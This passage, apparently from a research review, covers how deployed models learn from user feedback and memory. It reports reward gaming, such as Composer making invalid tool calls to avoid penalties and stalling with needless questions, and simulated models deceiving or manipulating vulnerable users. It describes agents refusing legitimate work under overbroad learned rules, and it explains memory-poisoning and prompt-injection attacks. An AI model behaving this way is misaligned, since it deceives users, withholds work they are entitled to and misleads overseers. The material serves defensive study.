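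A small minority of users is enough to cause this drift. Suppose 2% of users are easily influenced, and harmful encouragement earns +1 from them and −1 from everyone else, while sound advice earns 0 from both groups. A model that encouraged everyone would average 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training would discourage this. A model that can tell the groups apart can encourage only the 2% and average 0.02. The gain is small, but other users' ratings don't counteract it because those users never see the harmful answers. Honest examples fail to dilute a planted backdoor for the same reason, but here the behaviour develops without anyone planting it.

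If the model cannot tell which kind of user it is talking to, encouragement increases the expected reward in this example only when the user is more likely than not to be easily influenced. Williams and colleagues tested a version in which both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by their later replies. It acted harmfully in 75% of conversations with easily influenced users and 20% of conversations with other users.

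### How well the attempted fixes worked

The team first tried mixing standard safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour fell only a little. But the model's scores on public safety tests improved, so an operator could have wrongly concluded that the fix had worked. Those tests were already poor at detecting the harm. After training with users of whom 2% were easily influenced, the model scored no worse for sycophancy or toxic language than it had before.

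The second fix used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried filtering with a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the model still learned to behave badly from the borderline ones that remained.

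In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had access to the failed booking and instructions to treat hiding an error as deception, but it still let many of these conversations through. This behavior may be worse for an operator than the original lie, because customers would eventually discover the lie.

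The experiment shows what training on approval can produce, but gives little evidence of how often it happens. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting the harmful choice always led to a pleasant experience. The researchers admit that both conditions are unrealistic. The models were also small by later standards, although the same behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights. The weakest assumption was that some sincere users reward answers that may harm them, but it has since gained some support from the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied.

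### What happened with real users at Meta

Two studies from Meta show milder forms of reward gaming in live products. Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot to attract heart reactions. They compared three versions that differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts, using at least a million prompts from real users for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
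|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as a friendly end to a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model learned to say goodbye too early. With the highest weight, it sometimes said "bye" repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Because hearts are rare, the 28% increase amounts to about 280 more per million messages, while the number of answers containing "bye" rose by more than 20,000 per million. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, instead of adding the scores together.

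*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Version 12 looked like the best so far on the reward model for user traffic, which scored its answers above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons. The figure for successful versions had been between 50% and 65%. The reward model for internal test conversations scored version 12 higher in only 43.7% of comparisons. In a week-long live trial, use among active users fell by 2.9%, and the share of users who were active hardly changed.

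Training had pushed the model towards answers that the reward model scored highly even though its training data contained few like them, including some with many more emojis. Meta now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between its two reward models, as a warning. Nie and colleagues also found users' reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward, so they relied mostly on trained annotators. They used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to help select training examples.

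These safeguards protect Meta's measure of success, which is how much people use the product. Version 14, for example, raised use among active users by 11.2%. That figure doesn't measure whether the extra time left those people better off, and a system can pass all of these checks while becoming more compulsive to use.

### Cursor's Tab model

Cursor, the code editor that retrains its models several times a day, uses signals closer to the user's purpose. Its Tab model predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. A wrong suggestion is distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

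Jackson and colleagues explain the reward with an example in which Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model earns more reward by making no suggestion when p is below that level. The real reward is more complicated and depends on the suggestion's length.

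The training method needs examples from the model it is about to change, and reactions to an older version are less useful. Cursor therefore releases each updated model and collects new reactions to it, in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and programmers benefited mostly from fewer interruptions.

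### How Composer gamed its reward

In March 2026 Cursor described using the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor turns billions of tokens (fragments of text) from live use into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and tests the result for serious regressions. If the tests go well, it releases the new checkpoint. In live trials of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%.

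The post by Jackson and colleagues also reports two ways in which Composer raised its reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Suppose success scored +1 and failure −1. A valid attempt with a 20% chance of success would average −0.6, while a discarded one would count as 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

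In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward did not penalize excessive ones, and the share of conversations with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward until the rate was stable.

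Both problems have the same structure as Tab's reward, in which doing nothing gets a reward of 0. This is deliberate for Tab, because a programmer loses little when no suggestion appears. But a user who asks an agent to fix a bug loses a good deal when it does nothing, and Composer's reward did not account for that loss.

Penalising broken calls works less well on longer tasks because one failed call among hundreds barely changes the final reward, according to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*. For that version, Cursor inserted a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. It then trained the model towards the improved predictions that the hint produced, for that turn only.

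### When fast feedback helps

The three cases differ in what the training rewarded and in who could see the problem.

| Case | What training rewarded | Who noticed the problem | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Several signals, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Some staff testers, then users | Testers before launch; OpenAI acted two days after full release |
| Williams and colleagues' experiment | Ratings from simulated users | Researchers looking for it; public safety tests mostly missed it | The behaviour appeared within a few training rounds |
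| Cursor's Composer | Signals from users' responses and the agent's edits | Cursor's staff, who saw the editing rate fall | Not published; a new version can follow in about five hours |

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward gaming is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users want working code and will complain. They say each attempt therefore becomes "a bug report" for the company, and that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. But reward gaming occurs when the reward fails to capture what users want. In the one example where they explain how they found the problem, they found it through a separate measurement that the company happened to be tracking, the editing rate.

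Learning quickly helps most when a mistake shows up soon and the operator can measure it separately from the reward. Code that doesn't run meets both conditions, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. Fresh data can also keep a reward model accurate. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons up to September 2024. It predicted annotators' choices in live chats 61% of the time on that month's data but only 51% on December's, barely better than guessing.

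Frequent updates make drift worse when users like the mistake. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are flattering and each update raises the odds of flattery by 5%. With an update every five hours, the share reaches about 15% after two days and 36% after a week. With one update a month, it would still be under 11%. Real training would not progress so evenly, but the number of updates before anyone notices matters more than the size of each one. Updating every five hours is therefore much riskier for a company that needs a week to detect a problem than for one that needs an hour.

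For personal advice, even a week may be too short to reveal the harm, which may appear only after someone has quit a job or ended a relationship. Automatic updates several times a day are therefore much easier to defend for a code editor than for a chatbot that gives personal advice. Cursor expects its own feedback to slow down as agents take on longer tasks and users return only every few hours. It will then have fewer ratings to learn from, but users will be rating finished work.

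## Manipulation of memory and of learning within a session

A company can run a system that learns without changing its main model by attaching a component that learns instead. This may be a store of text, a small add-on whose weights change during a conversation, or a list of rules that an agent adds to after each attack. These changes take effect without a new checkpoint, so bad ones don't go through the tests that come with a release.

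### How a web page becomes a "fact"

An assistant with a memory can save things its user never said. Suppose someone asks for a summary of a web page, and hidden text on the page states that this user always prefers a certain brand. If the assistant saves the statement, it may recommend that brand for months. In ordinary prompt injection, planted text misleads a model during a single conversation, and the effect typically disappears when the conversation ends, as a security specialist explains in O'Flaherty (2026), *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*

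The attack works only if the assistant saves the false memory, retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues measured each step separately in *Hidden in Memory* (2026). Products differ most in how they retrieve memories. ChatGPT puts every saved memory into the prompt, so a false one is always present. Mem0, a memory system for agents, picks the entries closest in meaning to the new request. Claude relies on a language model's summaries of past conversations.

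The researchers hid instructions in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents, and used a second language model to improve the wording over many attempts. Some of the false memories were about the user's beliefs and preferences, and others were about actions, such as where to upload files. The table gives the range across six models for later requests related to the false memory.

| Step | Beliefs and preferences | Actions |
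|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes the false memory | 64–99.8% | 6.5–97% |
| The system retrieves it later | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| The assistant acts on it once retrieved | 42–85% | 60–89% |

Over all three steps, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of tests for beliefs and preferences and in 3% to 66% of those for actions. When the later request was unrelated, the attack succeeded at most 5% of the time.

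Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest model to fool when saving memories, and saved only 6.5% of the false ones about actions. But once the system had retrieved such a memory, the model acted on it in 60% of related tests. A model that rarely saves false memories may therefore still act on the ones it retrieves.

Pulipaka and colleagues also took some attacks that had worked in the laboratory and tried them on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22. Because the team chose attacks that had already worked, these figures show that real products are vulnerable but not how often an attack would succeed. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) tested five memory systems and found all of them susceptible, though the effects varied a lot.

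### Attempts outside the laboratory

The best-documented real attempts to manipulate an assistant's memory are advertising. In February, Microsoft (2026) described companies that put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a pre-filled prompt, which contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of checking links in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this type from 31 real businesses, some of them in health and finance. Ready-made tools for building the buttons were freely available.

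Each click can change only that user's saved memory. A popular button could affect thousands of people, but only by poisoning each person's saved memory separately, and each of them could delete the entry. Microsoft counted prompts rather than victims, so nobody knows how many assistants saved the instruction or changed a recommendation because of it. Success varied between assistants and over time, and several previously reported attacks no longer worked on Microsoft's Copilot. The report is good evidence that companies are trying this, but it gives little evidence of how much harm they have done.

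In June, Microsoft (2026) gave a hypothetical example in which a shared document contains hidden instructions for an assistant. The assistant doesn't act on them until days later, when an unrelated message from the user triggers them. It then changes its memory so that the attacker receives every update to the user's schedule. Microsoft based the example on cases that security researchers had reported to it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covers a similar threat model from the security company Forcepoint.

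One entry can harm many people only if they share a memory store. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues attacked popular agents that serve whole groups. One member sent ordinary-looking messages that entered the agent's shared memory, and the agent later carried out that member's instructions while working for someone else. Users can also harm each other by accident. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in which one user's benign information makes the results worse for another. For example, an agent might learn from one colleague to report sales without tax, then leave the tax out for an accountant who needs it included.

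### Routine chats that loosen an agent's limits

An agent's own user can also make its memory dangerous through ordinary requests. A user in a hurry might tell an agent to send one email without asking first, and the agent might record that this user doesn't want to confirm emails. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, call this form of drift unintended long-term state poisoning.

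The study tested OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that keeps its memory and standing instructions in text files. Its benchmark has 70 routine conversations of 24 turns each, covering seven patterns of interaction, five kinds of assistance and two languages, English and Chinese. Each also has four variants that add one planted instruction, for 350 settings in all.

After each conversation, the researchers compared the agent's files with the originals and calculated a Harm Score:

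HS = Σ W × (A + T + U) / 3

The sum runs over the files that changed. A measures how far the new text weakens the requirement to get the user's permission, T how far it widens the use of tools, and U how far it lets the agent skip checks on risky actions. Each is scored from 0 to 3. The weight W is 3 for core files such as long-term memory, 2 for files about the agent's identity or the user, and 1 for short-term notes. For example, an edit to long-term memory with A = 2, T = 1 and U = 0 adds 3 × (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 3 points. The highest possible total is 51, if the folder of short-term notes counts as one file.

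| Model running the agent | Routine conversations | Average of the four versions with a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

Xu and colleagues stress that routine chats did nearly as much harm as the strongest attacks. But each attacked conversation also contained the whole routine one, so the table suggests that the planted instruction added almost nothing for three of the four models. Either the ordinary part caused most of the harm, or the score has a high baseline and is sensitive even to fairly harmless edits.

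Some evidence supports a high baseline. Seven people judged 40 of the edits, and the score flagged 87% of those that most of them considered risky, but it often overstated the risk of minor ones. GPT-5.4 wrote the test conversations, and at least one of the seven patterns, "confirmation erosion", involved wearing down the need for permission, so the conversations were not a random sample of daily use. The team also built 50 conversations from real chats in two public collections, and these produced lower scores, though still above zero for every model. The score covers only what the agent wrote in its files. The researchers reset the agent after each conversation, so they did not test whether it would later do anything harmful.

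### Learning from each message

In test-time learning, a system trains on the text it receives while people are using it. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies a chatbot that does this with a LoRA add-on. The add-on starts each session empty, changes after each user message and disappears when the session ends.

After answering a message of n tokens, the system calculates how much the message surprised it:

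s = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

If s is above a threshold τ, the system takes one training step that makes the user's message more predictable, and multiplies the loss for that step by the weight

w = λ e^(s − τ)

Otherwise it skips the message. An s of 3 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of about 5%. With τ = 3 and λ = 0.1, a message with s = 4 has a weight of 0.27 and one with s = 5 has a weight of 0.74, so unusual text counts for more. The main experiments used τ = 0, which lets in almost every message.

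The system trains only on the user's messages, so the attacker writes all of the training text, unlike someone who attacks through ratings.

The researchers prepared 100 sequences of 12 messages. Each began harmlessly and moved in small steps towards a harmful request in the last message. They sent every sequence to two copies of a model, one that learned from the first 11 messages and one that was frozen. Both copies could see the conversation so far, so the comparison isolates the effect of learning. A separate model judged whether the last answer gave real help with the harmful request.

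| Model | One answer, frozen | One answer, learning | Any of ten answers, frozen | Any of ten answers, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

On average, learning raised the success rate by 13 percentage points for a single answer and by 22.25 points when the attacker had ten tries.

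Feng and colleagues then let the model answer the same messages but trained the add-on with other text. Most of the increase disappeared when that text was harmless questions on the same topic, harmful questions on another topic, or unrelated instructions. The text therefore had to be both harmful and on the topic of the final request. In another test, they kept Qwen3-8B's trained add-on but deleted the conversation. The model then complied with the final request 8% of the time, up from 1% without the add-on, but with requests from the other 99 sequences only 2% of the time. The training had therefore weakened the model's safety on one subject rather than in general.

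The learning did not consistently help two other multi-step attacks, which kept openly harmful text out of the earlier messages. One attack's success rate on Llama for a single answer fell from 35% to 23%.

Here the attacker gets the harmful answer, and the add-on disappears afterwards, so other users are safe. They would be at risk if an operator kept the add-on or shared it between users, but the study did not test this. It also used only small models, with about 4 to 8 billion weights.

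Checking messages before learning from them worked much better than checking the add-on afterwards. A separate safety model flagged all 100 attack sequences before the last message, on average at about the seventh message. A detector that looked for suspicious changes in the add-on flagged none of them, although 73 had succeeded. A version that checked every update flagged 80% of the attacks but also 81% of ordinary conversations. The screening result depends on attacks becoming openly harmful along the way, and an operator would also need to know how often the screen stops innocent users.

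### Security rules learned from past attacks

Some defences for agents also learn. Self-Evolving Defense (SED) uses a language model to judge what an agent has done. If the model judges an episode harmful, SED writes a security rule and applies it from then on. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) found that these rules can become so broad that the agent refuses legitimate work.

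In a simulated version of the workplace chat service Slack, an agent obeyed a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. SED correctly recognised this as an attack, but the rule it wrote often treated adding people as dangerous in itself. Before this episode, an agent running on the model Nemotron completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people. Afterwards it completed only 18, or 36%. Its success on unrelated tasks stayed at 100%. It also still blocked all 60 attempts to repeat the original type of attack, so an operator who tested only security would have missed the problem.

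The same thing can happen without an attacker. SED's judge sometimes classified harmless but sensitive actions as attacks, such as adding a colleague from the same company or summarising a restricted channel for someone with access to it. SED could then learn a restrictive rule from the false alarm. Noor and Jiang observed this but did not measure how often it happens.

To limit the damage, an added broadness check runs before SED saves a rule. A language model writes eight legitimate requests of the same kind as the attack, and the check tests whether the rule would block them and whether the rule takes account of who made the request. If the rule is too broad, SED has up to two attempts to narrow it, and the new version must still catch the original attack.

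| Defence | Legitimate requests completed, Nemotron | Legitimate requests completed, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| SED after one attack | 52% | 44% |
| With one matching harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| With the broadness check | 88% | 60% |

The 52% comes from a separate batch of runs, and its difference from 36% could be due to chance. The simpler fix in the second row, which gives SED one harmless example to compare with the attack, did better on gpt-oss-120b, so the check is not clearly the best option, though it does avoid having to choose the example by hand. Neither fix restored full performance, partly because the agent sometimes refused a request even when the rule contained the right exception.

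The attack works only if the agent first obeys the hidden instruction. Three newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, resisted the instructions in these tests, so SED had no attack to learn from. A more resistant model does not prevent false alarms, though, because those come from the judge.

### Recording where memories come from

The most common safeguard for stored text is a label that records its source. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a system that sets a trust level for each entry according to how it arrived. The system trusts what the user types and distrusts web pages, tool output and messages from other agents. The label does not show whether an entry is true, so the system may trust a user's mistake and distrust an accurate web page.

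Such labels would probably not stop the advertising buttons that Microsoft found. The planted prompt appears in the box where the user types, so the system would label it as the user's own words unless it also tracked which prompts came from links.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured how well labels protect against manipulation and how much they interfere with ordinary work. Six models played an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions, and each encountered 150 planted items, such as a false bank account for a supplier. In one version, the model saw the labels but could ignore them. In another, the surrounding software enforced them, so the model needed the user's approval to start a payment or send data based on a distrusted memory. Motwani then repeated the test without planted items to see how many requests each model completed correctly without involving the user.

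| Model | Attacks that worked: no defence / labels shown / labels enforced | Completed without the user, no attacker: no defence / labels shown / labels enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% / 67% / 5% | 100% / 93% / 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 75% / 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% / 1% / 0% | 95% / 82% / 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% / 15% / 0% | 98% / 90% / 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 70% / 86% |
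| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% / 1% / 0% | 89% / 75% / 86% |

Showing the labels was enough for four models, but Llama mostly ignored them. An operator can't be sure how the next model will behave, which is a good reason to enforce the labels in software. Microsoft reaches the same conclusion in its design principles.

Every model ended at 86% because of how Motwani built the test. Fifteen genuine facts came from outside sources, such as a supplier's email, and each required one exchange with the user the first time a payment or message depended on it. The test counted 105 requests of all kinds, so 14% of them required an exchange. The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many outside facts an assistant relies on, not on how often it uses each one.

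The careful models repeated more questions when the trust labels were not enforced. The system regularly merged entries on the same subject and gave the merged entry the lowest trust level among them. After a user confirmed a bank account, the next merge could mark the answer as distrusted again, and the model would ask the same question. With enforcement, the system never merged trusted entries with distrusted ones, which prevented this problem.

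Stricter rules can block many more legitimate actions. Motwani cites a study by Cerruti and colleagues in which filtering memories by source reduced unauthorised actions but also cut legitimate ones from 93% to 53%.

The planted items in Motwani's test were simple and were not adapted to the defence. Attackers who adapt can do better, at least against defences that rely on instructions to the model. Pulipaka and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 saved 95% of false memories without carefully optimised instructions and 6% with them, but an attack designed with knowledge of those instructions raised the share to 65%.

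### Expiry dates, separate stores and asking the user

An expiry date limits how long a planted memory can stay stored before it takes effect. In Motwani's test, distrusted entries expired after 20 sessions. This does not stop an attack that succeeds sooner, and it also deletes useful facts. With enforced labels and expiry, the share of requests for which the assistant no longer had the right detail rose by one to four percentage points. Facts the user had confirmed did not expire, which kept the loss small.

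Keeping each user's memory separate stops one person's entry from reaching another, but each user then has to teach the assistant the same things. A support agent that learns how to fix a printer for one employee would have to learn it again for the next. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes sharing practical experience between users while keeping their preferences separate. This recovers some of the lost learning, but a false instruction that passes for practical experience could still spread. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that moving an entry from a private store to a shared one can also give a second agent access to information collected for a different task.

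An operator can also check each entry before saving it. Microsoft says its Copilot scans for planted instructions and tests whether an explicit change to its memory fits what the user asked for. *MemPoison* (2026) found that existing checks are much less effective against attacks that do more than corrupt an entry directly.

To deal with routine chats, Xu and colleagues built StateGuard, which reviews each change to the agent's files after a conversation and undoes the dangerous ones. The strongest version, in which three models voted, cut the Harm Score to between 0.03 and 0.14 and missed only 4% to 5% of the risky changes, for less than half a cent per conversation. But it also undid 49% to 61% of the harmless changes, so an agent with this protection would lose about half of what it had properly learned. The low scores are also less impressive than they look, because a defence that undid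 every change would reduce the score to zero.

The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm a doubtful change instead of undoing it. With so many false alarms, the user would be asked about roughly half of all harmless changes, and people who see too many such questions tend to approve them without reading. In Motwani's simulation, a user who approved one in ten bad requests let through 5% of the attacks on Llama, and one who approved half of them let through 15%.

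Asking the user about a fact when the assistant first needs it, as Motwani's system does, usually requires fewer questions than asking before the assistant saves it, because many saved facts never affect a payment or a message. The user also has more reason to look closely at a bank account when money is about to go there. However, false entries stay in memory until then and can still influence anything the system doesn't treat as risky, such as a product recommendation.

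## Separating helpful users from hostile ones

An operator can protect the update loop by leaving hostile users' input out of training, if it can tell which users are hostile. A hostile thumbs-up looks the same as an honest one, so the operator has to judge it by the text it is attached to, by what else the user has sent, or by what happens when the system learns from it.

### Judging the message and judging the user

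*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared several filters on a benchmark called SafetyMix. The task was to train a small language model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, such as insults, using labels from users who sometimes lie. Each training set had 200 messages, about ten per user, and the test set had 1,000 correctly labelled messages.

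The researchers simulated seven types of user:

| User | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary | Correct |
| Troll | Ordinary | Reversed 80% of the time |
| Master troll | Hard to classify | Reversed 80% of the time |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | Random 80% of the time |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and hard | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and hard | Always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight troll | Hard to classify, all unsafe | Always "safe" |

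A hard unsafe message might be offensive without containing a swear word. In each test, half of the users were helpers and half were trolls of one type.

The simplest filters judge one message at a time:

1. Split the training data into several parts and train a model on all but one of them.
2. Use that model to predict the labels in the part left out.
3. Where the prediction and the user's label disagree, reverse the label or discard the message.
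4. Do the same for every other part, then train the final model on the corrected data.

A user-level filter starts the same way but counts how often each user disagrees with the model, then discards everything from users who disagree too often. A combined version also discards suspicious messages from the remaining users.

A softer method gives each message x a trust score:

score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g

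Here f(x) is the probability that the model gives to the user's label, and g is the average of f over the same user's other messages. The constant α sets how much the message itself counts. Suppose two users mark the same message as safe, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.4. If α is 0.5, the label scores 0.65 when it comes from a user whose other labels average 0.9, and 0.3 when they average 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter would keep the first user's label and discard the second's.

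The table gives the final model's error for some of the user types. Error is averaged over safe and unsafe messages, so guessing would give 50% error.

| Method | Helpers only | Trolls | Safe trolls | Lazy trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% | 16% | 21% |
| Reverse suspicious labels | 6% | 23% | 18% | 11% | 29% |
| Discard suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 20% | 8% | 31% |
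| Discard suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 13% | 38% |
| Discard both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Soft trust score | 4% | 15% | 17% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect filter | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

Judging users and messages together worked best against ordinary trolls, cutting the error from 31% to 12%. Judging users alone did worse than judging messages alone, probably because it discards a troll's correct labels along with the false ones and keeps the false labels of any troll it misses.

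The combined filter also threw away a lot of good data. Against ordinary trolls, it caught 83% of the false labels, but only 54% of what it discarded was false. The loss was worth it when half of the users were trolls. When everyone was honest, most of the filters made the model slightly worse.

### When the filter learns from the trolls

Every filter that reversed or discarded data raised the error from 21% to between 28% and 38% against gaslight trolls, who send only unsafe messages and mark them all as safe. Training on a blend of the user's label and the model's own prediction left the error at 21%.

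This is probably because the checking model has learned from the same trolls. About 10% of the messages in the benchmark's source data were unsafe. If that also held for the helpers, a typical training set contained about 10 unsafe messages with the right label and 100 with the wrong one. A model trained on this mixture learns to label subtly offensive text as safe, so its labels match the trolls' and conflict with those of a helper who correctly marks such text as unsafe. Ju and colleagues point out that the data contained no correctly labelled examples of hard unsafe text to counter the trolls' labels.

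The filters that judged single messages found only 12% of the false labels, and 71% of the labels they reversed or discarded were correct. With so few correct examples of unsafe text, losing even a handful could do a lot of damage. But this doesn't explain the worst result, 38% error, which came from the filter that discarded whole users, because everything that filter removed was mislabelled. The paper gives no reason for this result.

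This type of attack is realistic, because a person carrying out the coin-flip attack on a chatbot also approves only false statements and may be the only user to mention the subject. If the attacker spreads the ratings over many accounts and a checking model is trained on some of those ratings, its judgments will tend to match the rest. An operator can avoid this by training it only on trusted data, but that data may contain nothing about an obscure subject.

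### Testing what each example does

Another approach is to measure the harm directly. Nelson and colleagues did this with the defence they tried on their spam filter, which they call "reject on negative impact". For each new message, it does the following:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing mail.
2. Train one small filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
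3. Compare how many of the 50 test messages each filter gets right.
4. Repeat this five times, average the difference and reject the new message if it makes the results much worse.

Adding a message stuffed with dictionary words made the small filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate emails on average. For ordinary spam, the increase was at most 4.4, so a cut-off between the two figures separated the two kinds of message perfectly. If the mail used for the test already includes an attacker's messages, both filters may be poisoned and comparing them means little, so a public system should use trusted data instead.

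The defence requires ten small training runs and 500 test classifications for each new message. In a larger follow-up experiment, it made training about a hundred times slower and rejected roughly 3% of ordinary mail. This may be acceptable for a spam filter, but testing a million examples one by one is infeasible for a chatbot like Meta's. The operator could test batches instead, such as everything from one group of accounts, but a few bad examples could then go unnoticed among many good ones.

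In the follow-up, the defence still missed three quarters of the spam aimed at one future email, even when the attacker had guessed every word of that email. It would also miss invented facts such as the wag and the drizzle, because a general-knowledge test doesn't reveal them.

### Correcting ratings instead of discarding them

Trusted data can also show how unreliable a rating is likely to be. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate two error rates for each answer: μ, the chance that users mark it as bad if it is good, and ν, the chance that they mark it as good if it is bad. They then replace the rating r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, with

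(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

Suppose μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.3. A positive rating becomes 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, and a negative one becomes −0.5. A good answer gets a positive rating 90% of the time, so its corrected ratings average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1. For a bad answer, the average is 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0. The errors cancel out on average, so the operator doesn't have to discard any ratings. The method applies the same idea to the training loss.

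The method estimates the error rates by comparing unreliable examples with similar ones from a small trusted set, which was 5% of the training data in the main experiments. The method was the most accurate of 21 denoising methods on three datasets by the paper's main measure, R², on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On a safety dataset, R² rose from 0.65 without correction to 0.80. The best method that used no trusted data reached 0.77, so most of the gain did not require trusted data.

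Pan and colleagues simulated the errors, so their experiments did not test the correction against people trying to defeat it. Their proof also requires μ + ν to be below 1. At exactly 1, a rating carries no information, and above 1 it is evidence for the opposite rating. Ordinary carelessness rarely raises the sum that high, but attackers who supply most of the ratings on a small subject could push it past 1.

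### What BlenderBot 3's users did

The most detailed public record of helpers and trolls among a live chatbot's users comes from BlenderBot 3, which Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. The chatbot is obsolete, but few companies have published comparable data. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analyses 227,637 conversations from the chatbot's first three and a half months.

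They estimated that about 30% of people behaved in an adversarial or toxic way, and they counted 26% of conversations as adversarial. Both figures depend on a low threshold, because a conversation counted as adversarial if an automatic safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. In a conversation of average length, about 23 messages, two flagged messages were enough.

Paid raters then judged samples of the messages:

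| Measure | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Users' messages judged good | 75% | 46% |
| Users' messages judged inappropriate | 4.8% | 23% |
| Chatbot's messages judged good | 86% | 77% |
| Chatbot's messages judged inappropriate | 0.6% | 2.4% |

The share of trolls depended partly on publicity. Xu and colleagues report much less hostility during a small trial before the launch than after it, when many people wanted to argue about politics or about Meta and its chief executive. A chatbot's approach may matter too. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots talked to people who had posted toxic comments. Overall, 21% of the conversations involved trolling or hostility, but the share with hostility fell from 29% in the first wave to 11% in a second wave that used a different approach.

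BlenderBot 3's users could rate its messages and give a reason for a thumbs-down. Their ratings were informative but often disagreed with those of the paid raters, who rated as good 45.8% of the messages users had flagged as inappropriate, 38% of those flagged as off topic and 53% of those flagged as nonsensical. A thumbs-up added little information, since the paid raters approved of 90% of messages with a thumbs-up and 82.5% of unrated messages.

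People who were rude to the chatbot still gave fairly honest ratings. Of the messages flagged as inappropriate, raters judged 50% to be good in adversarial conversations, compared with 44% in standard ones. An operator that discards every rating from a hostile conversation would therefore lose much useful feedback.

### Raw, cleaned and paid labels

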